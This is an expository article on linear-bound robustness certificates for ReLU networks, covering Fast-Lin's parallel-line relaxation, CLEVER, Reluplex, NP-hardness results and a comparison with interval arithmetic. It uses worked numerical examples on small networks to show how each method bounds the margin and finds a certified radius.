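# Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN: Linear-Bound Robustness Certificates for ReLU Networks

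## What a certified radius is and why it is hard to compute

Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN are algorithms for proving that small changes to a neural network's input cannot change its decision. For a given network and input, each computes a certified radius, and no change smaller than this radius alters the decision. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, and CROWN followed later that year. The certified radius may be smaller than the largest safe radius. Every known method of finding the largest safe radius can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, and results in complexity theory explain why.

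### ReLU networks and the size of a change

A ReLU network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer but the last then replaces each negative result with zero. This replacement, max(0, y), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and each single number that passes through it belongs to one neuron. A network with three layers computes

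f(x) = W3 · max(0, W2 · max(0, W1 · x + b1) + b2) + b3

where the W's are the weight matrices and the b's the biases. In an image classifier, x lists the pixel values (784 of them for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits) and f(x) holds one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's decision.

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that someone who knows such a classifier's network can often make it misclassify an image with a change too slight for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

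A norm measures how slight a change to the input is. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel, the l-1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and the l-2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The l-p ball of radius epsilon around the given input x0 contains all inputs within distance epsilon of x0 in the l-p norm. The l-infinity ball is a box, because each pixel can increase or decrease by up to epsilon independently of the others.

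Let c be the class the network predicts for x0 and j a rival class. The margin g(x) = fc(x) − fj(x) is the predicted class's score minus the rival's, and the decision against that rival stands as long as the margin is positive. The minimum adversarial distortion, r0, is the size of the smallest change to x0 that alters the decision. It can be defined against a single rival or against all of them, and the value for all rivals is the smallest of the single-rival values. A certified radius is a proved lower bound on r0. Zero is always valid but useless, so the goal is to prove a bound close to r0.

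### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

Three kinds of number circulate in this literature as measures of robustness, and they stand in different relations to r0.

An attack is an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example. When it succeeds, the size of the change it found is an upper bound on r0, the size of the smallest successful change. But an adversarial example may exist within epsilon of the input even if an attack finds none there, as *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes. Even good attacks find changes larger than r0. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes experiments that started with adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, one of the strongest of its day, and used an exact verifier to search for the closest adversarial example.

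Unlike an attack, a certificate proves that every point in a ball around the input keeps the same predicted class, so the ball's radius is a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

The CLEVER score is neither. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a few months before Fast-Lin, and largely the same people wrote both papers. The score rests on sound reasoning. Suppose the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance in a ball of radius R around x0. Then it cannot fall from g(x0) to zero within the smaller of g(x0)/L and R, so that smaller value is a true lower bound on r0. L is the local Lipschitz constant, which for a smooth function equals the largest size of the gradient in the ball.

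Nobody can check the gradient at every point, so Weng and colleagues sampled it. They drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball, kept the largest gradient norm in each batch, and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to those 500 maxima. This distribution, which comes from extreme value statistics, has a finite upper limit, and they used that limit as the estimate of L. If the estimate is too low, the score g(x0)/L is too high and may exceed r0.

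The CLEVER score is sometimes too large to be a lower bound. On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the paper compares l-2 scores with the CW attack on 100 images. With the least likely class as the target, on 25% of the images the score was larger than the change with which the attack had already succeeded, so it cannot be a lower bound there. The same comparison in the l-infinity norm produced no such case, and the paper describes the l-2 overshoots as fairly small, but a user with only a single score cannot tell whether it is too large.

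*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) makes the objection general: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Its counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network, rounding every pixel to one of about 255 levels. This barely changes the images or the network's vulnerability. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and the CLEVER score indicates a highly robust network. Because CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp so narrow that random samples almost never land on it. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a follow-up by CLEVER's developers, responds to a related concern about saturated output units by noting that CLEVER uses the raw class scores. It treats non-differentiable layers such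 as the staircase as the remaining concern. Handling these layers better would improve CLEVER's estimate but would not make it a guaranteed bound.

The Fast-Lin paper reports all these numbers for a toy MNIST network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, as l-infinity averages over 100 images. Fast-Lin certified a radius of 0.0309, CLEVER estimated 0.0428, the exact value of r0 was 0.0777, and the CW attack succeeded at 0.0806. With a second hidden layer of 20 neurons, the gap between the attack and r0 was larger: the attack succeeded at 0.0811, while r0 was 0.0682. On average, CLEVER's estimate here was below r0 and closer to it than the certified radius was, but only the certified radius is proven not to exceed r0.

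### Why some neurons make the problem combinatorial

The exact values in that comparison came from a method that works only on very small networks. The ReLU's kink at zero makes exact computation hard on larger ones.

Suppose we have proved lower and upper bounds, l and u, on the value entering a neuron's ReLU for every input in a ball. These are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its value through unchanged for every input in the ball. If u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and its ReLU acts as a linear function over the ball. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning it may be on for some inputs in the ball and off for others.

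When every neuron is stable, the network is linear on the ball, and the margin is g(x) = a · x + b for some vector a. Its minimum on the ball is g(x0) − epsilon · ‖a‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (for an l-infinity ball, ‖a‖q is the sum of the absolute entries of a). The ball is safe if this minimum is positive, which takes one multiplication and one subtraction to check once g(x0) and ‖a‖q are known.

This no longer works when some neurons are unstable. Fixing each unstable neuron as on or off makes the network linear again, but only on the part of the ball where that pattern occurs, and k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k patterns. Checking one pattern means solving a linear program (minimising a linear function subject to linear constraints), which computers do efficiently, but there may be too many patterns to check. Twenty unstable neurons allow about a million patterns, forty allow about a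 trillion, and 300 allow a number with 91 digits. Many of these patterns will not occur for any input in the ball, but identifying them also takes computation.

### How Reluplex splits cases

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an exact verifier that delays splitting into cases for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and repeatedly adjusts variables that lie outside their limits, until all constraints hold or no adjustment can help. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input.

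In a small example from the paper, a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. The task is to determine whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero, so the output is too low, and the algorithm raises it to 0.5. The output must equal the sum of the two hidden values, so the algorithm also sets the value leaving the first neuron to 0.5. This violates that neuron's ReLU constraint, because the value entering it is still 0, so the algorithm raises the entering value to 0.5 as well. That changes x to 0.5 and the value entering the second neuron to −0.5. The second neuron's output is already 0, as its ReLU requires. All constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and the algorithm found it without considering the on and off cases separately.

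These repairs do not always converge, so after repairing the same ReLU five times, Reluplex splits the search into two branches. One assumes the ReLU's input is at most zero and the other assumes it is at least zero, so the ReLU is linear in both. Each split also tightens the limits on other variables, which can make unstable neurons stable. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the rest. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each. On the properties that Reluplex settled, splits were nested to an average depth of at most 69, though some queries still ran for many hours.

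Reluplex checks robustness by searching the ball for an input at which the rival's score at least matches the predicted class's. Such an input is an adversarial example, and if Reluplex proves that none exists, the ball is safe. Repeating the search with larger and smaller balls narrows the range that contains r0. For one input to a collision-avoidance network, Katz and colleagues found that r0 was between 0.025 and 0.05. The method needs the ball to have flat sides, so it works for the l-infinity norm and, with an extension, the l-1 norm, but not the l-2 norm. Other exact verifiers give every ReLU a binary on/off variable and use a mixed-integer solver. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that this approach is two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, though its worst-case running time is still exponential.

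### Verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also gave a reason to expect that worst case. They argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, differs from NP.

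The hardness proof translates 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three entries that are variables or their negations. The task is to assign true or false to every variable so that each clause has at least one true entry. If true is written as 1 and false as 0, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) equals 1 when at least one of a clause's entries q1, q2 and q3 is true, and 0 otherwise. A network that computes this expression for every clause and adds the results outputs the number of clauses exactly when its inputs satisfy the formula.

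Network inputs are real numbers, however, so the proof needs a device that forces them to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the published device did not work. It required max(0, e − x) + max(0, x − 1 + e) to lie between 0 and e, for a very small e. This holds for every x between 0 and 1, not only for x near 0 or 1 as intended. They replaced it with |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is built from two ReLUs and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

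Sälzer and Lange found a second gap in the other half of the argument. Katz and colleagues had offered the satisfying input as the short proof of a "yes", but had not shown that such an input can always be written in few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which can be guessed and then checked by solving the linear program that remains. The 2021 journal version of Reluplex repaired the forcing device in a different way but kept the flawed argument about inputs. The theorem still holds, and Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, credits it to both teams. Proving a network safe means showing that no violating input exists, so Wurm lists the verification of output ranges as co-NP-complete. An adversarial example is easy to check once found, but there may be no short proof that none exists.

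Sälzer and Lange later proved that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In their construction, the task is to decide whether the output can reach a certain threshold when each input ranges from 0 to 1. These inputs form an l-infinity ball of radius 1/2 around the midpoint, so the hard cases include the kind of question a robustness certificate answers. The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is capped, but having few inputs helps much less. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved hardness results that hold even with the input dimension as a small parameter. They also showed that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

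*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies networks chosen by an adversary, with a little random noise added to every weight and bias. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all such noisy networks, so the hardness does not depend on precisely set weights. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard. Neither does any other result in this area, since each concerns the worst case.

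### Even a rough guarantee is out of reach

If r0 takes too long to compute, one might accept a certified radius r that is always at least half of r0, or a tenth. The ratio r0/r is called the approximation ratio, and many NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that guarantee a bound on it. For l-1 robustness, Weng and colleagues proved in the Fast-Lin paper that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum l-1 distortion of a ReLU network with n neurons within a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. This rules out guaranteeing any fixed ratio, or even one that grows with the size of the network but stays below ln n, which is about 9 for ten thousand neurons.

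The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which is to take a collection of sets that covers n elements and find the fewest of those sets that still cover them all. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this smallest number within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP. Weng and colleagues turned each set-cover problem into a network whose r0 equals that number.

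In the simplest version, each set has one input, which is 1 if the set is chosen and 0 if not. Each element has one hidden unit, which computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the number of chosen sets that contain the element. The unit is therefore 1 if the element is covered and 0 if not. The output is max(0, v − n + 1), where v is the number of covered elements and n is the total number of elements, so it is positive only when every element is covered. Suppose there are four elements and the sets are A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 4} and C = {2, 3}. Choosing A and C leaves element 4 uncovered, so the output is max(0, 3 − 4 + 1) = 0. Choosing A and B covers every element, so the output is 1. With no set chosen, the output is 0. The l-1 size of a change from that input is the number of inputs switched on, so the size of the smallest change that makes the output positive equals the number of sets in the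 smallest cover, which is 2 in this example. An algorithm that bounds r0 within some ratio therefore bounds the size of the smallest cover within the same ratio.

With real-valued inputs, an attacker could exploit this network by choosing many sets fractionally. The full proof therefore passes each input through an extra unit that is positive only if the input exceeds 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of sets. Each element's unit takes the maximum of these values over the sets that contain the element, and the output is the minimum over all elements. The output is then positive only if every element belongs to a set whose input exceeds 1 − 1/d, so choosing sets fractionally reduces the size of the attacker's perturbation by at most a fraction 1/d.

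The theorem uses n for the number of neurons, but its proof uses n for the number of elements, and the real-valued construction needs more neurons for the d extra units and for computing the maxima and minima. The total is still bounded by a power of n, so the growth is still logarithmic, but the constant in front of ln n is probably better read as "some positive constant" than as exactly 1. Under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that 3-SAT takes exponential time), the paper extends the result from polynomial-time algorithms to some that run considerably longer.

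The theorem covers the l-1 norm and the worst case, and a network that encodes a set-cover problem has little in common with one trained to recognise digits. A fast certificate may well come close to r0 on many networks, but if P and NP differ, it cannot be guaranteed to do so on all of them. CLEVER is fast but provides no proof. Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN provide one, but it does not show how far the certified radius lies below r0. That distance has to be measured case by case, against an exact verifier where one finishes and against the best available attack otherwise.

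## Fast-Lin: enclosing each ReLU between two parallel lines

When every neuron is stable, the margin is a linear function on the ball and one formula gives its minimum. Fast-Lin extends this approach to networks with unstable neurons by enclosing each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. It uses these lines to build a linear function of the input that lies on or below the margin throughout the ball. If the minimum of that function over the ball is positive, the margin is positive too and the ball is safe. Otherwise, the ball may or may not contain an adversarial example.

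### Two lines around one neuron

Let y be the value entering an unstable neuron's ReLU, and let l < 0 < u be its pre-activation bounds. Between l and u, the graph of the ReLU runs flat from the point (l, 0) to the origin and then rises with slope 1 to the point (u, u). The straight line joining the two end points has slope

d = u / (u − l)

and equation d·(y − l). It lies on or above the graph because the graph bends upwards, and every other straight line that stays above the graph between l and u is at least as high.

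There is more choice below the graph. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, since for positive y it rises no faster than y, and for negative y it is at most zero. Fast-Lin uses the slope d again, so that the two lines are parallel:

d·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ d·(y − l) whenever l ≤ y ≤ u

A pair of lines that encloses an activation function in this way is a linear relaxation. This one is the parallel-slope relaxation, because both lines have the same slope. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* calls it the "parallelogram relaxation", after the shape that the two lines form with the vertical lines at l and u.

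Suppose l = −1 and u = 3. Then d = 0.75, the lower line is 0.75·y and the upper line is 0.75·y + 0.75. The upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval and is 0.75 too high at y = 0. The lower line meets the ReLU at y = 0 and is 0.75 too low at both ends, where it gives −0.75 instead of 0 on the left and 2.25 instead of 3 on the right. The vertical distance between the lines is always −d·l. If l were −0.1 and u were still 3, the distance would be about 0.1, so a neuron that is barely unstable introduces little error.

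Stable neurons introduce no relaxation error. If l ≥ 0, both lines are y (d = 1), and if u ≤ 0, both are zero (d = 0).

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and the margin

g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − ReLU(2·x1 + 5) + 7

at the input x0 = (0, 0), where g = 1 − 5 + 7 = 3. Changes are measured in the l-infinity norm, so in a ball of radius epsilon each input ranges from −epsilon to epsilon.

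When epsilon = 1, the value entering the first neuron, x1 + x2 + 1, ranges from −1 to 3, so this neuron is unstable and its ReLU is enclosed between the two lines just described. The value entering the second neuron, 2·x1 + 5, ranges from 3 to 7, so this neuron is on throughout the ball. It stays on for every epsilon below 2.5, which covers all the radii considered here.

To bound g from below, each term in the sum has to be replaced by something no larger. The first neuron enters the margin with weight +1, so its lower line goes in. Had the weight been negative, a larger ReLU value would have made the margin smaller, and the upper line would have been the right one. For an upper bound on g the rule is reversed. The second neuron's ReLU is simply 2·x1 + 5, so

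g(x) ≥ 0.75·(x1 + x2 + 1) − (2·x1 + 5) + 7 = −1.25·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 2.75

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, where it equals 2.75 − 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.75. Fast-Lin therefore guarantees that g ≥ 0.75 throughout the ball, so the decision cannot change there.

The true minimum is also easy to find for this network. Raising x1 by one unit adds at most 1 to the margin through the first neuron and always subtracts 2 through the second, so the margin is smallest when x1 is at its maximum, epsilon. Lowering x2 never increases the margin, so x2 can be set to its minimum, −epsilon. The first neuron then receives 1, and the margin is 1 − (2·epsilon + 5) + 7 = 3 − 2·epsilon. At epsilon = 1 the true minimum is 1. The exact radius r0 is 1.5, where the point (1.5, −1.5) brings the margin to zero.

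Fast-Lin's bound at epsilon = 1 is 0.25 below the true minimum. All of this error comes from the first neuron's lower line. At the worst point, (1, −1), the ReLU's value is 1 and the line's is 0.75.

The same minimisation works for any l-p ball. As in a network with only stable neurons, the largest possible decrease from the value at x0 is epsilon·‖a‖q, where a holds the coefficients and the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. For the l-infinity ball, the q-norm is the sum of absolute coefficients used above (q = 1). In an l-1 ball, the absolute changes to the inputs can sum to at most epsilon, and the decrease is largest when only the input with the largest absolute coefficient changes (q = infinity). In an l-2 ball, the worst change points directly against a, and the decrease is epsilon times the Euclidean length of a (q = 2). Fast-Lin can therefore handle all these norms without an optimisation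 solver.

### Unrolling a deeper network

With more hidden layers, Fast-Lin starts at the output and replaces one layer of ReLUs at a time until only the input is left. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) calls this "backward bound propagation", which is unrelated to the gradient back-propagation used in training.

Take a three-layer network with a single output, and let z1 and z2 be the vectors of values entering the ReLUs of the first and second hidden layers. The output is

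W3 · ReLU(z2) + b3

Suppose for now that the pre-activation bounds of all hidden neurons are known. Let D2 be the diagonal matrix that holds the slope d of each neuron in the second hidden layer, including 1 for neurons that are always on and 0 for those that are always off. Replacing every ReLU in this layer by one of its lines turns the weights W3 into

A2 = W3 · D2

Slopes are never negative, so each nonzero entry of A2 has the same sign as the weight it came from. For a lower bound on the output, an unstable neuron with a positive entry takes its lower line, d·y, which adds no constant. One with a negative entry takes its upper line, d·(y − l), which does add a constant. To keep track of these constants, let H2 be a vector that contains l for every unstable neuron with a negative entry in A2 and zero for every other neuron. Then

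output ≥ A2 · z2 + b3 − A2 · H2

Since z2 = W2 · ReLU(z1) + b2, the right-hand side equals (A2 · W2) · ReLU(z1) plus constants. This has the same form as the original output, with A2 · W2 in place of W3 and one layer fewer. Repeating the step gives A1 = A2 · W2 · D1, and substituting z1 = W1 · x + b1 gives A0 = A1 · W1. The result is a linear function of the input:

output ≥ A0 · x + b3 + A2 · (b2 − H2) + A1 · (b1 − H1)

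For any number of layers, the recursion is A(k−1) = A(k) · W(k) · D(k−1). It starts from the last weight matrix times the last D, and D(0) is the identity matrix.

The upper bound has the same form:

output ≤ A0 · x + b3 + A2 · (b2 − T2) + A1 · (b1 − T1)

Here the vectors T2 and T1 replace H2 and H1. They contain l for the unstable neurons with a positive entry in A, because those neurons take the upper line when computing an upper bound. Since l is negative, the T terms raise the upper bound and the H terms lower the lower bound.

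In the small network, A1 = (0.75, −1) and A0 = (−1.25, 0.75). The only unstable neuron has a positive entry in A1, so H1 = (0, 0) and T1 = (−1, 0). The lower function is the one found above, −1.25·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 2.75. The upper function is 0.75 higher everywhere, and its maximum over the ball is 5.5. Fast-Lin therefore proves that the margin lies between 0.75 and 5.5. The margin's true range is 1 to 5.

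With more than one hidden layer, Fast-Lin chooses a neuron's line by the sign of its combined effect on the output. Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer feeds two neurons in the second, with weights 2 and 3, and the entries of A2 for those two are 1 and −1. Its combined weight is 2 − 3 = −1, so Fast-Lin uses its upper line for a lower bound on the output. The effects along the two paths partly cancel before the line is chosen. A method that bounded each second-layer neuron separately and then combined the results would lose this cancellation.

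The error from replacing ReLUs with lines accumulates over the network. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* proves a limit on this error for parallel lines, given the pre-activation bounds. To compute the limit, multiply the vertical distance between each neuron's lines by the absolute weight of the neuron's output in the linear approximation of the network's output, then sum over all neurons. In the small network, the only nonzero term is 0.75 · 1, so the limit is 0.75. The actual errors were smaller, 0.25 for the lower bound and 0.5 for the upper.

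### Why equal slopes save work

The lower and upper functions share the matrix A0 and all the intermediate A matrices. A neuron's two lines are parallel, so switching between them changes only a constant, and the signs in A affect only the H and T corrections. Weng and colleagues say this is the key to the method's speed.

Equal slopes save the most computation in the hidden layers, where Fast-Lin has to bound many neurons at once. W3 has one row per third-layer neuron, so the product W3 · D2 · W2 · D1 · W1 contains the coefficients for all of these neurons, and it serves for both their lower and their upper bounds. With unequal slopes, a first-layer neuron may need different slopes for different third-layer neurons, because it can have a positive effect on one and a negative effect on another. D1 would then no longer be a single matrix. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds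 for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) notes that CROWN, which chooses the lower slope separately, needs as many copies of the matrix product in the intermediate layers as there are neurons to bound.

The released program (Zhang, 2018) follows the same scheme in *bound_fastlin_fastlip.py*. As it steps back through the layers, it keeps a single array for A and two running totals for the corrections, one for each bound. When it reaches the input, it has two linear functions with the same coefficients, and it bounds them as if they were a one-layer network.

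### Bounds for the hidden neurons

The derivation so far assumed that l and u were known for every hidden neuron. Fast-Lin computes them layer by layer from the input, using the same formulas.

The values entering the first hidden layer are linear in the input, so their limits are exact. For a neuron with weight row w and bias b, the limits are w · x0 + b ± epsilon·‖w‖q. In the small network, this gives 1 ± 2·epsilon for the first neuron and 5 ± 2·epsilon for the second.

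For the second hidden layer, Fast-Lin treats the network as if it ended with that layer's weights and biases. Each value entering a neuron there is then an output of a two-layer network, so unrolling gives lower and upper bounds on it using the first layer's limits. These bounds become the second layer's l and u, which determine the slopes and corrections needed to bound the third layer, and so on up to the output. If the limits for all earlier layers are correct, their lines are valid over the whole ball, so the limits computed for the next layer are also correct.

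Every new layer requires unrolling back to the input, so the number of matrix products grows with the square of the number of layers. To reuse some of the work, the algorithm in the Fast-Lin paper saves the A matrices from one layer and multiplies them by the next layer's weights and slopes. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived the same layerwise procedure from the dual of a linear program.

From the second hidden layer on, the computed limits are usually wider than the true range. This moves a neuron's two lines further apart and can make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose a neuron's input truly ranges from 0.2 to 2, but the computed limits are −0.5 and 2.5. The neuron is always on, so its output equals its input and needs no approximation. Fast-Lin still encloses it between two lines about 0.42 apart, and this error widens the limits of the neurons after it.

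### Bounding the margin directly

If Fast-Lin bounded each class's score separately, it could underestimate the margin between the predicted class and the rival. The ball would be safe if the predicted class's lowest possible score exceeded the rival's highest possible score, but those two scores may occur at different inputs, and then their difference is smaller than the margin at any input in the ball.

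Bounding the two scores separately can lose the certificate for the small network. Suppose its margin is fc(x) − fj(x), where fc(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) + 7 and fj(x) = ReLU(2·x1 + 5). At epsilon = 1, the lower line gives fc ≥ 7 − 0.75 = 6.25, with its minimum at x1 = x2 = −1. The rival's score, fj, is at most 7, which it reaches at x1 = 1. Subtracting gives a lower bound of −0.75 on the margin, which certifies nothing, whereas bounding the margin as a single function gave +0.75.

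Fast-Lin therefore replaces the last layer with a single-output layer before unrolling the network. The new layer's weights are the predicted class's row of the last weight matrix minus the rival's row, and its bias is the predicted class's bias minus the rival's. The network's output is then the margin between the two scores, so Fast-Lin combines each hidden neuron's effects on both scores before selecting one of that neuron's two bounding lines.

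This gives a radius for one target class, and covering all of them means repeating the calculation for each. At a given epsilon, the bounds on the hidden neurons are the same for every target class, so only the last step changes.

### Searching for the radius

The steps so far test a single epsilon. The certified radius should be as large as possible, but most networks have no simple formula for it, because epsilon affects the pre-activation bounds, which in turn affect every slope and correction.

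The small network is an exception. For epsilon above 0.5 its first neuron is unstable, with l = 1 − 2·epsilon and u = 1 + 2·epsilon. Its slope is therefore d = (1 + 2·epsilon)/(4·epsilon), and the lower function is

(d − 2)·x1 + d·x2 + d + 2

Since d is less than 2, the absolute coefficients add up to (2 − d) + d = 2, and the minimum over the ball is d + 2 − 2·epsilon. Setting this to zero and multiplying by 4·epsilon gives

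8·epsilon² − 10·epsilon − 1 = 0

The positive solution is epsilon = (10 + √132)/16, or about 1.343. Fast-Lin's bound is positive for every smaller epsilon, so the method certifies about 90% of the exact radius of 1.5.

In general, Fast-Lin uses a binary search over epsilon, trying a larger value if the lower bound on the margin is positive and a smaller one if not. On the small network, a search that starts at 1 and then tries 2 proceeds as follows.

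| Epsilon | l and u of the first neuron | Slope d | Lower bound on g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 and 3 | 0.750 | 0.750 | pass |
| 2 | −3 and 5 | 0.625 | −1.375 | fail |
| 1.5 | −2 and 4 | 0.667 | −0.333 | fail |
| 1.25 | −1.5 and 3.5 | 0.700 | 0.200 | pass |
| 1.375 | −1.75 and 3.75 | 0.682 | −0.068 | fail |
| 1.3125 | −1.625 and 3.625 | 0.690 | 0.065 | pass |

If the search stopped here, it would return 1.3125, the largest value that passed. Weng and colleagues allowed at most 15 steps in their experiments. In this example, 15 steps would bring the result to within about 0.0001 of the limit.

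Each test computes its own limits and lines for its own epsilon, so a pass proves that the ball of that radius is safe, regardless of the other tests. The certified radius is therefore valid even if a poor starting point or an early stop makes it smaller than necessary.

This matters because a binary search works best when every epsilon below some threshold passes and every epsilon above it fails, and Fast-Lin does not guarantee that pattern. Consider a network with one input and the margin

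g(x) = 16·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(5·x + 20) + 26.1

at x0 = 0. The second neuron is on for all inputs between −2 and 2. At epsilon = 1.5, the first neuron has l = −2.5, u = 0.5 and d = 1/6, and Fast-Lin's lower bound on the margin is about −0.07, a fail. At epsilon = 2 it has l = −3, u = 1 and d = 1/4, and the lower bound is +0.1, a pass. The larger ball gives the lower line a steeper slope, which makes it more accurate for positive values of x − 1, where the minimum happens to lie. The pass at 2 proves that the smaller ball is safe as well, so the failure at 1.5 was a false alarm. A search that began at 1.5 and went down would return a radius below 1.5. That answer would be valid but smaller than the radius Fast-Lin could have proved.

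### Where interval arithmetic loses information

Interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation, gives a simpler certificate that uses no sloped lines. It keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. To find the lowest value entering a neuron in the next layer, it multiplies each positive weight by the lowest value of the neuron it comes from and each negative weight by the highest, then sums these products and adds the bias. To find the highest value, it swaps the lowest and highest values in this calculation. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the neuron's output range, and the procedure repeats layer by layer until the output.

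In the small network at epsilon = 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 3, and the second's lies between 3 and 7. The lower bound on the margin is 0 − 7 + 7 = 0, and the upper bound is 3 − 3 + 7 = 7. For epsilon between 0.5 and 2.5, the lower bound is 2 − 2·epsilon, which reaches zero at epsilon = 1.

| Method | Range of g at epsilon = 1 | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 to 5 | 1.5 |
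| Fast-Lin | 0.75 to 5.5 | 1.343 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0 to 7 | 1.0 |

Interval arithmetic allowed the first neuron to output 0 while the second output 7. Each value is possible separately, but no single input produces both. The first requires x1 + x2 ≤ −1, which means x1 ≤ 0 because x2 is at least −1, while the second requires x1 = 1. An interval doesn't record which inputs made a neuron's value high or low, so interval arithmetic bounds the next layer as if that layer's inputs could vary independently. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) also attributes the looseness of interval bounds to the omission of dependencies between neurons.

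Fast-Lin keeps this information because its bounds remain functions of the input. In the lower function at epsilon = 1, x1 has a coefficient of 0.75 from the first neuron and −2 from the second, which add up to −1.25. Increasing x1 raises both neurons' values, and their effects on the margin partly cancel.

Interval arithmetic can give a loose bound even when no neuron is unstable. For epsilon below 0.5, both neurons in the small network are on, and the margin is exactly 3 − x1 + x2. Fast-Lin gives the true minimum, 3 − 2·epsilon. Interval arithmetic gives 3 − 4·epsilon, because it adds the effects of x1 on the two neurons, which have sizes 1 and 2, instead of subtracting one from the other.

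In a deep network this happens again at every layer. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) found that on a normally trained network more than 95% of neurons were unstable and linear bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than interval bounds. The paper used CROWN and a variant that needs less computation, not Fast-Lin, but all three methods keep the bounds as functions of the input.

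### When interval arithmetic gives the better bound

Fast-Lin can also give a looser bound than interval arithmetic, even for a single neuron. Suppose the output is ReLU(y), with y between −1 and 3. Interval arithmetic returns the correct minimum, 0. Fast-Lin's lower line is 0.75·y, so it returns −0.75, the line's value at y = −1. Both methods return the correct maximum, 3.

*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* shows that this asymmetry is general. For a single layer of ReLUs, the upper bound from parallel lines is always exact, because the upper line meets the ReLU at y = u. The lower line meets the ReLU only at zero, so it lies below the ReLU at y = l, where the line reaches its minimum.

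The error can be large enough that Fast-Lin fails to certify a decision that cannot change. Take the margin ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) + 0.5 at x0 = (0, 0). It is at least 0.5 for every input, so no perturbation can alter the decision, and interval arithmetic proves this for every epsilon. Fast-Lin's bound at epsilon = 1 is −0.75 + 0.5 = −0.25, and its certified radius is only about 0.81. In the earlier example, the second neuron moved the worst point to y = 1, where the sloped line was fairly accurate. Here there is no second neuron, so the worst point is at y = l, where the line is furthest below the ReLU.

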